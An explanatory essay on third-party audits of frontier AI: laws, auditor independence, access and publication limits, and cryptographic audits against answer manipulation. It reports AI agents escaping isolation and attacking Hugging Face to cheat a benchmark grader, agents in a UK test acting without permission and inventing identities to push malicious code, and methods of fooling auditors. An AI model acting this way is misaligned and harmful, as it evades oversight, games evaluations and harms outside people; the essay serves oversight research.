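Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises the laws on AI auditors that three US states passed in 2026. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and gave testimony for hearings on the California bills.

The Illinois law, SB 315, requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, and sets rules for the auditor's access, record-keeping and publication of the results. California mainly regulated the auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will convene working groups to write standards for them, and AB 1405 sets up a public register and bans anyone who isn't on it from selling AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, which legislators may consider in early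 2027.

None of the provisions the Coalition describes stops developers from choosing their own auditors. The Coalition compares AI auditors to the big accounting firms, whose clients also hire and pay them. California's register and Virginia's possible licences could keep incompetent firms out of the market, but Gujarat already had that kind of safeguard when its audits were failing.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by two policy researchers, proposes a system much closer to the Gujarat experiment. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the system with fees from companies that opt in. According to the memo, AI safety claims "rely entirely" on the companies' own tests or on assessors the companies select. This is slightly exaggerated, because organisations such as Epoch AI test released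 models without a developer's invitation, but those tests mostly measure capability.

Because companies opt in to the clearinghouse, one that disliked its auditor could stop paying and leave, which would restore much of the pressure that random assignment removes. Even Gujarat's compulsory system had this problem. About 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the old system.

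Washington has also discussed something closer to self-regulation. In July 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers and gets its money from them. Such a body could take the choice of auditor away from individual developers, but they would still fund it collectively.

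| | Gujarat's old system | White House accord | State laws of 2026 | Proposed clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | The plant | The company | No outside body in the provisions described | The clearinghouse |
| Who pays? | The plant | The company, presumably | No rule in the Transparency Coalition's summary | Companies that opt in, through fees |
| Who sees the findings? | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board | The public, to the extent Illinois requires publication | Not among the memo's four recommendations |
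| Who accredits? | The regulator | Nobody named | California will register auditors; Virginia may license them | The clearinghouse |

### The case for letting the company choose

Few people have the skills to audit an advanced AI system, and a developer is well placed to know who they are. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. An auditor assigned by lottery might lack half of those skills, or spend most of the contract learning how the company works.

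Duflo and colleagues suggest making each assignment last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn about a client. That would keep most of the benefit of experience without letting the company pick its auditor. A clearinghouse could also restrict the draw to teams with the right skills, if there were enough of them.

Confidentiality is another reason for caution, because an auditor may need to see unreleased models, security weaknesses and trade secrets, and a developer will want to know who is handling them. But an accrediting body could impose the same security rules on every firm on its list, and a developer could object to a particular firm for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor. If developers could refuse firms without giving a reason, they could keep refusing until they got a lenient auditor.

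Speed matters more in AI than it did in Gujarat, where audits were annual. A developer may release several models in a year, and waiting for an official to appoint an auditor each time could delay a launch or leave the auditor only a few days to work. Appointing one auditor per company for several years would avoid most of these problems, but it would also give the auditor and the company time to become friendly.

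Supporters of the present system can also argue that the threat of a ruined reputation should make auditors careful. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and collapsed after the fraud there came to light. But Andersen approved Enron's books despite that threat. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in a market with only a few large audit firms, and they found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat, but they doubt that reputation is enough without oversight. They mention a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

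Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving outside evaluators desks inside AI companies. In an essay of 12 September 2026, he said that those at Anthropic would have the right to publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko reports that Chiodo expects such evaluators to make friends at the Friday drinks and find it harder to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor who directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". She also expects decisions about what to remove to be political and commercial.

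Both critics work in or near the auditing business, but the risk they describe doesn't depend on who hires the evaluators. An auditor chosen at random could also befriend the staff they audit after working beside them for two years. Rotating auditors regularly would help, but some expertise would be lost. The right to publish is an advantage over the White House accord, though its value depends on who settles disputes over deletions.

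Gujarat's repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI evaluation than its lottery. Two technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, so a large and consistent gap suggests that one of them is cheating. In AI, a change of harness can produce a large gap without any cheating, as it did with Astra's puzzle games. A second auditor's different result could cast doubt on the first only if both auditors used the same model, harness and settings.

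Many safety questions have no standard measurement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement on the key risks or how they might arise. An auditor's independence is also of little use if the audit addresses the wrong question. The same organisation's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

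A public body can be biased too, as Poland's election commissions were. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies more open to partisan influence, which is partly why its memo proposes private auditors under a clearinghouse instead of government inspectors. But the government would oversee the clearinghouse too. Choosing auditors by lot would limit partisan influence, because officials couldn't send a friendly auditor to a favoured company, although someone would still decide which audit firms go into the draw.

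## How are outside auditors of AI systems kept out or ignored?

Even an auditor with no ties to the developer needs access to the system. AI developers can shut auditors out completely, as a government does when it expels election observers, but they also have milder options. A developer can refuse access, ban the auditor's account or forbid testing in its terms of use. It can offer only black-box access, allow too little time and computing power for a proper test, or limit what the auditor publishes. It can also cooperate throughout the audit and then do nothing about the findings.

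### Two precedents from social media

One of the best-documented cases comes from social media rather than AI. New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook using a browser extension that volunteers installed to copy the adverts Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, which also cut them off from Facebook's advertising archive.

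Facebook said the extension collected data about people who hadn't agreed to it, and cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that these people were advertisers whose names already appeared on public adverts. Two days after the ban, the FTC wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that its order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and Facebook conceded that the order hadn't forced it to act. Facebook had some reason to worry about privacy, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic's app that collected data about users' friends. But that doesn't explain why Facebook also cut off the researchers' access to an archive it had built for outsiders to use.

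The EU's Digital Services Act gives qualified researchers a legal right to some of this data, namely material that is already public on large online platforms. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly because X's terms banned these researchers from collecting public data independently and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The fine also covered X's paid "verified" badges and its advertising archive, so the total doesn't show the penalty for blocking researchers alone. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court. Enforcement was slow, since the Commission had opened the case almost two years before the fine.

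### Refusing access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, usually tests advanced models before their release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time AISI missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, in September 2026. Anthropic's reported decision caused fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced AI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

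Later that month, AISI also missed testing Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This time the White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a US official who told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it may also explain the decision on Mythos 5.1. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. That's a reasonable aim if a new model can find weaknesses in those systems, but it only justifies delaying the British tests, not cancelling them.

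The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode differs from the exclusion of election observers, because the government that asked for AISI's exclusion had no score of its own at stake and planned to run tests itself. But it does show that a third party's request was enough to keep AISI out, because AISI had no legal right to access the models.

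A developer can also keep almost everyone out by not releasing a model. Anthropic announced a model's ability to find security flaws but held the model back as too dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief scientist, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, criticised Anthropic for this in comments the institute republished. She said that Anthropic hadn't reported how many false alarms the model raised, and that experts couldn't check its claims without at least a limited release for independent evaluation. The model may be too dangerous to sell, and the company may also benefit from claims that few people can test.

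### Account bans and the safe harbor proposal

Anyone can test a released model as a customer, but they must then follow the company's terms of use. In late 2023 the film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near-copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned him after he published his first results, and again when he continued testing with new accounts. Around the same time, the company added a rule to its terms of use against trying to violate copyright. Because Southen could only show that the system infringed copyright by getting it to do so, collecting the evidence broke the rules.

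OpenAI's o1 model caused a similar dispute in September 2024. OpenAI emailed warnings to users who tried to make the model reveal its hidden reasoning, and threatened to cut off their access. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, managed a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems. OpenAI had said it hid the reasoning partly to protect its competitive advantage.

In March 2024 a group of researchers proposed a "safe harbor" to protect this kind of work. In the legal part, AI companies would promise not to sue people who tested their systems in good faith and followed the usual rules for reporting flaws, such as giving the company time to fix them. In the technical part, the companies would protect those people's accounts, because a researcher who was safe from a lawsuit could still lose their account during a test. Companies would either let an independent body such as a university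 approve researchers in advance or give suspended researchers an independent appeal.

In computer security, many companies already promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly. After reviewing the policies of seven AI companies, a team proposed that AI developers follow this practice. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). When HAI published the brief in February 2025, no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

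The broadest commitment since then is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their models, except models that are no riskier than others already judged safe enough. They also promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or for publishing what they find. The evaluators must follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

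This is close to a safe harbor, but it covers only evaluators whose applications the company accepts. It would not protect someone like Southen, who started testing without asking. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise that could cover such people, but only at companies that choose to adopt it.

### What different kinds of access reveal

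Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. That is enough for some audits. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure what an auditor gains from seeing more of a model, sending it more queries or having more computing power.

Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the model's output. At the next level, it also saw the model's numerical confidence in that output. Further levels added the hidden layers, the intermediate calculations between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the probe together to see whether more of one could make up for less of another, such as how many extra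 queries would compensate for a hidden layer the auditor couldn't see.

| Auditor's question | Systems tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer report the model's real answer, or its answer to a different input? | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially the early ones |
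| Is the model's reply a lie? | 4 large language models | The first hidden layer opened to the auditor, with modest gains from queries and probe size |

Basic statistics explains the result for the first question. The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Suppose a hiring model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. With 50 queries per group, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so the auditor can't distinguish the 10-point gap from zero. With 5,000 per group, the standard error falls to about 1 point, and the auditor can measure the gap without looking inside the model. A developer that wants to protect its internals could therefore offer this auditor more queries instead of internal access. More queries would be much less useful to an auditor who suspected the developer of swapping answers.

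More access didn't always help. When the probe hadn't seen a particular kind of lie in training, extra layers sometimes made no improvement, while a larger probe still helped. The researchers also knew the right answers and could train the probes on them, which real auditors can seldom do. The lie-detection test, which used models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, was more realistic than the fairness test, whose classifiers had only five inputs each.

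Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which researchers had hidden an objective in a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team with only black-box access didn't. This is limited evidence, because it was a single game and the teams may have differed in skill. Still, both studies suggest that auditors need deeper access when the system or its developer may be hiding something. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour and sells such evaluations, argues that evaluations have to be hard to game where the risk is losing control of the system. It also points out that developers grant access to unreleased models voluntarily.

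### Six days at OpenAI

Auditors with good access also need enough time to use it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said that it tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 over a relatively short time with simple harnesses, and that more effort would probably have brought out higher performance. A hurried test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how a few more days can help investigators. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which could not be solved in the required way. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how to cheat the benchmark's automatic grader.

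OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their terms in unusual detail. They accepted no payment and agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested, about matters such as the agents' instructions, reasoning and attempts at concealment. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded events after 13 July, although the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued past that date.

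The original plan was for two days on site. During that visit and a second one, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On a third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the main message board, including some they already had. The investigators could test this larger set for gaps. They took a random sample of 100 messages, looked for the action that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. They say the extra visits substantially improved their understanding and led them to revise the report heavily. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back, the public would have a less accurate account, and the investigators might not have known how much they'd missed.

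The investigators were limited more by time than by computing power, because OpenAI provided about $400,000 of free use of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. They had six days to study some 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave most of the reading to Sol. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time. Sol was also an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it.

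The other 95% were copies of an internal research model that the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore study what the agents had done, but couldn't rerun the situation with one detail changed to find out why. METR asks for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

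Goyal and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this the only external investigation of the incident, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions that the security company CrowdStrike, as an adviser to OpenAI, also helped validate key findings. The investigators were grateful for the cooperation and called the exercise an excellent precedent. They got far more than black-box access, but OpenAI still controlled the questions, the dates and most of the evidence.

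### Who decides what the auditor can publish?

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms of their work and state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them disclose the removal. They reported no such removal. Readers can also see that something was redacted from a passage on how the internal model was trained and used.

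For an earlier study, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, and METR wrote each company a private report. The companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR released, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. This veto probably made it easier to persuade four competitors to take part, but it also lets each company hold back its most embarrassing evidence.

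Anthropic used a better arrangement for its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. At Anthropic's request, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted report, and its published review addressed the redactions. The public still couldn't read the redacted passages, but METR had read them and could object.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) after Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other company leaders backed the idea of evaluators working inside AI companies. The signatories ask for the same access as senior staff doing similar risk assessments, direct contact with the company's board, and protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report. Under their proposal, companies could redact findings only temporarily, to protect intellectual property,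 customers, privacy, security or public safety. Many of the signatories run evaluation organisations that would get work from such a scheme.

Amodei's terms would also let Anthropic remove legally privileged information. That could matter a lot after an accident, because companies often investigate accidents through their lawyers. According to Just Security's summary of *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) argues that a meaningful and transparent evaluation system needs more than Anthropic's approach.

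### Why developers restrict access

Outside testing can cause damage. On 28 July 2026 AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides the sender. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of a hacking test and found that in 10 of them an AI agent had acted without permission against real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that 17 of these 19 actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code. The code wasn't accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

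AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Anthropic has since imposed security requirements on outside evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. That seems sensible, but keeping outsiders away wouldn't remove the danger, because the Hugging Face attack began in a test that OpenAI ran itself.

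A model that is useful to an auditor can also be useful to a criminal or a competitor. To measure how much a model could help someone build a weapon, an auditor may need a version that doesn't refuse such requests. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that even black-box access can let people copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, or recover some of its training data. Anthropic (2023) told the US government that auditors should be security-conscious and able to protect valuable intellectual property. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the leading developers, says few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Developers have an interest in saying so, but the incident at AISI suggests that even a well-funded government tester can make security mistakes.

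Auditors also need to keep their questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators particularly badly, and considers cryptography and special hardware that would let a test run without either side seeing the other's material.

These are good reasons to check who an auditor is, make them work on a secure site, or delay publishing a flaw until the company has fixed it, but much weaker reasons to let the company choose the auditor's questions or decide what the final report says.

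### Legal rights of access

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model, a right that AISI lacked in September. The Commission can do this to check whether a company complies with the act when the company's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU market. It can demand access through the company's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

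Only the Commission holds this right. A university researcher who wants to test a model can't invoke it. By contrast, the Digital Services Act lets a qualified researcher ask X for data. An independent expert gets access only if the Commission decides to investigate and picks that person, so the power's value depends on how often the Commission uses it.

American law gives outsiders less. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", but defines them narrowly around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger the duty to report, because it began during an evaluation. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood though no law required it to, and it could have refused to let them return. Illinois's new law on yearly audits sets rules for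 the auditor's access, but those audits cover the company's practices and won't necessarily follow an incident.

### Findings that get no public answer

Auditors can have full access and publish all their findings without changing anything. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, is the largest attempt so far to measure how often this happens. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about advanced models.

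The researchers classified a minority of those findings, 211, as warnings, meaning evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, judged by the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the team had set in advance. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

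The study counts a finding as answered only if the company announced a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said publicly that the finding had prompted it. For example, an institute might report a way around a model's safeguards and the company might fix it within a week, but if the next system card says only that the safeguards have improved, the study would count the finding as unanswered.

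Companies have understandable reasons to stay quiet about a repair. A detailed announcement could help attackers identify older models that still have the flaw, or help someone suing the company. The company may also think the finding is wrong, or see no reason to credit the evaluator because it already knew about the problem. For a finding from August 2026, companies had only about three months to respond publicly before the study came out.

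Some companies do credit outside auditors. Anthropic has said that tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, materially improved the security of its systems. A general acknowledgement like this shows that the company acted on some findings, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

Governments didn't respond much more visibly. The Belfer Center found a documented effect on policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, and only one involved a binding measure. The study's conclusion is more cautious than the 86% figure might suggest: there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that others can verify, which doesn't mean that they ignored 154 warnings. If they had quietly fixed half of them, 77 significant risks would have remained unfixed, but the public record doesn't show whether the true number is higher or lower. Casper also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter,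 so he has taken a side in the debate over access.

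## Can an auditor who is let in be shown a false picture?

An auditor with good access, enough time and the right to publish can still report a false result, because a company that recognises an audit can treat it differently from ordinary use. In Ghana, some registration fraud moved to places without observers. An AI company could separate audits from ordinary use more easily, since an auditor usually works through a known account, at an agreed time, and often with questions from a public benchmark. The best-documented cases come from a carmaker and a social media company.

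### Cars that recognised the test

US regulators measure a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. From 2006, Volkswagen's engineers worked on a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, but realised they couldn't do so with a car that enough people would buy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognised the published test and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the United States.

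The laboratory test couldn't expose this because the controls switched on during the test. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), researchers at West Virginia University, instead put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

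The road tests showed a discrepancy but not its cause. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees gave regulators data and presentations that pointed to innocent mechanical faults. The company also told them that a software update would improve durability and emissions, but the update made the cars better at recognising the test. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including conspiracy and obstruction of justice. Its settlement requires it to road-test its cars with the same type of equipment the university used.

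### Searches that came back clean

Meta's case involves its Ad Library, the public archive of adverts from which it had shut out New York University's researchers. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using the library to look for scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which would cost it money. Reuters obtained internal documents about Meta's response and published them in a 2025 investigation, which Interaksyon republished as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026).

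Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for most when looking for scams. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted the adverts that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 a week, and none on the last four days of the effort. One document described the aim as making the material "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta later prepared similar keyword lists for other countries.

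Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said this was not misleading, because the company had removed the adverts from its platforms as well as from the library. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. The deletions did protect some users, which Volkswagen's software never did. But they also stopped the regulators' searches from being a fair sample. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 scam adverts and the regulators' usual searches find 400 of them. If the platform deletes those 400, the same searches find none, but users can still encounter the other 9,600.

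The documents are good evidence that Meta wanted to influence what regulators saw. They don't show how much fraud remained outside those searches, or that the clean results changed Japan's policy. A legislator from the governing party did praise the improvement, and Japan didn't introduce the rule Meta had feared.

### How two answers can hide a gap

In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) cite the Meta case as an example of what happens when a company can see an auditor's queries. They study an AI system that answers yes or no, such as one that approves or refuses loans. The auditor measures the fairness gap, which for loans is the difference between the approval rates of two groups, A and B.

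The system passes if the gap between the two groups' approval rates is no larger than a tolerance set in advance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, and the auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each group. The system approves 110 from group A (0.55) and 98 from group B (0.49). The gap is 0.06, so the system should fail. But each answer changes its group's approval rate by 0.005. If the company reports two of group A's approvals as refusals, that group's rate falls to 0.54, the gap falls to 0.05, and the system passes. The company has changed only 2 of the 400 answers, and its customers still get the same decisions as before.

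This is even easier when the groups differ in size. If only 40 of the 400 applications came from group B, changing one answer in that group would move its approval rate by 0.025.

An auditor can look for altered answers by mixing in canaries, queries whose true answer the auditor already knows. For example, the auditor might have put the same application through the company's public service earlier. If the company alters the answer to a canary, the auditor catches it. Godinot and colleagues give the chance of this as

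1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

where

- *n* is the number of queries in the audit,
- *m* is the number of answers the company alters,
- *k* is the number of canaries, and
- *q* is the chance that the company can't tell a canary from the other queries.

If the company alters two of 400 answers and can't recognise any of the 20 canaries (*q* = 1), the chance of detection is 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or about 9.5%. If it had to alter 40 answers, the chance would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%. If it could recognise every canary, *q* would be 0 and so would the chance of detection.

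The auditor would need well over 100 canaries for an even chance of catching two altered answers. Collecting that many known answers may be impractical, so Godinot and colleagues instead try to make the company alter more answers.

### Hiding the real questions among others

Their protocol, called R²esPIR, keeps the company from learning which questions count. The organisers of the Moscow experiment kept their list of polling stations secret for much the same reason. The audit has three steps:

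1. The company and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate questions, say 2,000.
2. The company answers all of them and commits to the answers, by sending the auditor a short code calculated from the whole table. The code doesn't reveal the answers, but it lets the auditor detect any later change to the table.
3. The auditor picks 400 questions at random and retrieves only those answers, without the company learning which ones.

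The last step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for looking something up in a database without its owner learning which entry was looked up. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 at the position of the wanted answer and a 0 everywhere else. The company's computer multiplies the encrypted list by the table and sends back a result that only the auditor can decrypt. Since the calculation uses the whole table, the company can't tell which answer the auditor took. The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, so the company reveals nothing extra about its system.

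A company that wants to cheat now has to alter answers throughout the 2,000 candidates. With 1,000 applications from each group, hiding a gap of 0.01 takes ten changes instead of two. The extra changes don't help the auditor by themselves. A canary is no more likely to have its answer altered, because ten out of 2,000 is the same half a percent as two out of 400.

The detection rate improves because the company also needs a safety margin. The 400 selected questions might by chance show a larger gap than the 2,000 do, so a company that reduced the overall gap to exactly 0.05 would fail about half the time. Godinot and colleagues prove that a company can pass with probability at least 1 − *δ* if it makes this many changes in the right places:

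(*g* − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*) / *n*<sub>min</sub>)) × *N*<sub>min</sub>

Here *g* is the true gap among the candidates and *ε* is the tolerance. The size of the smaller group is *n*<sub>min</sub> in the audit and *N*<sub>min</sub> among the candidates. The square root is the safety margin.

In the loan example, a company that accepts a 5% risk of failing (*δ* = 0.05) gets a margin of about 0.21. That exceeds the tolerance of 0.05, and a gap can't be below zero, so the best it can do under this formula is remove the whole gap of 0.06. This takes 60 changes, or 3% of the candidates, and an auditor using 20 unrecognised canaries would catch it about 46% of the time.

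Even with no gap among the candidates, the company would fail the audit about a quarter of the time, as would an honest company with no gap, because 400 questions are too few to measure the gap precisely enough. A regulator that wants to enforce a tolerance of 0.05 fairly therefore needs to ask more questions, whether or not it hides them.

### What the protocol achieves in tests

Godinot and colleagues trained classifiers on three public datasets and calculated what it would take to hide half of each system's gap. The audit covered half of the candidates, and each canary had an 80% chance of going unrecognised. The table gives three of their seven results.

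| System and groups compared | True gap | Changes needed: questions known / hidden | Detection with 50 canaries: known / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal risk scores, by race | 0.164 | 39 / 156 | 68% / 90% |
| Credit card defaults, by gender | 0.028 | 38 / 152 | 20% / 36% |
| Hate speech detection, by language | 0.008 | 7 / 26 | 1.5% / 2.8% |

With few canaries, hiding the questions roughly doubled the chance of detection in all seven tests. This is because the safety margin was always larger than the tolerance, so in the calculation the company removes its whole gap instead of half of it, which doubles the share of altered answers.

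These detection rates may be too favourable to the protocol. The formula gives a number of changes that is sufficient for the company to pass, with a cautious safety margin, so fewer may be enough. For the criminal risk scores, a rough calculation with the normal distribution suggests that about 95 changes would give the company an 80% chance of passing. Fifty canaries would then catch it about 75% of the time, only a modest improvement on 68%. The detection rates also come from the formula, not from a test in which a company tried to evade the audit.

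A more basic limit is that canaries can miss manipulation that takes only a few changes. In the hate speech case, the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates and the gap was tiny, so even 50 canaries almost never caught the manipulation. Godinot and colleagues recommend balancing the groups, which an auditor can often do when choosing the questions.

The cryptography takes little computing time. Retrieving an answer from a table of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond, so 400 retrievals would take less than half a second. With a table of 8 gibibytes, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. The company also has to prepare the table and run its system on every candidate, most of which the auditor will never look at.

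The company still knows all the candidates, so it could treat them fairly and go on discriminating against everyone else, especially if the candidates don't resemble its real customers. A stronger system would let the auditor submit encrypted questions that the company had never seen, but running a large model on encrypted data is still too slow and expensive for most purposes. The commitment also proves only that the company didn't change its answers later, so the auditor still needs canaries to check that the answers came from the system customers use.

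### From yes-or-no answers to language models

The mathematics doesn't depend on how the system works, but it does require that one altered answer have only a limited effect on the score. Godinot and colleagues extend it to another fairness measure and expect it to work for systems with more than two possible answers. Many language model benchmarks limit the effect of each answer because the grader marks it right or wrong. On a benchmark of 500 items, one altered answer changes the score by 0.2 percentage points.

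The gain would be smaller, though, if the benchmark has no pass mark. A developer that wants to add 2 points to its score has to falsify about 2% of the answers whether or not it knows the audit questions, so canaries would be about as likely to catch it either way. A larger candidate set could still make cheating harder. Refusing a loan application on paper takes no effort, but a developer that wants to fake correct answers to hard mathematics problems has to obtain them, perhaps from specialists who need days for each one. This protection disappears in a test for dangerous abilities, where the developer would want a low score and wrong answers are easy to produce.

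Canaries are also less reliable with language models, whose replies vary from run to run. If a model solves a problem nine times out of ten, one wrong answer during the audit proves nothing. The auditor would have to repeat canaries or compare patterns across many.

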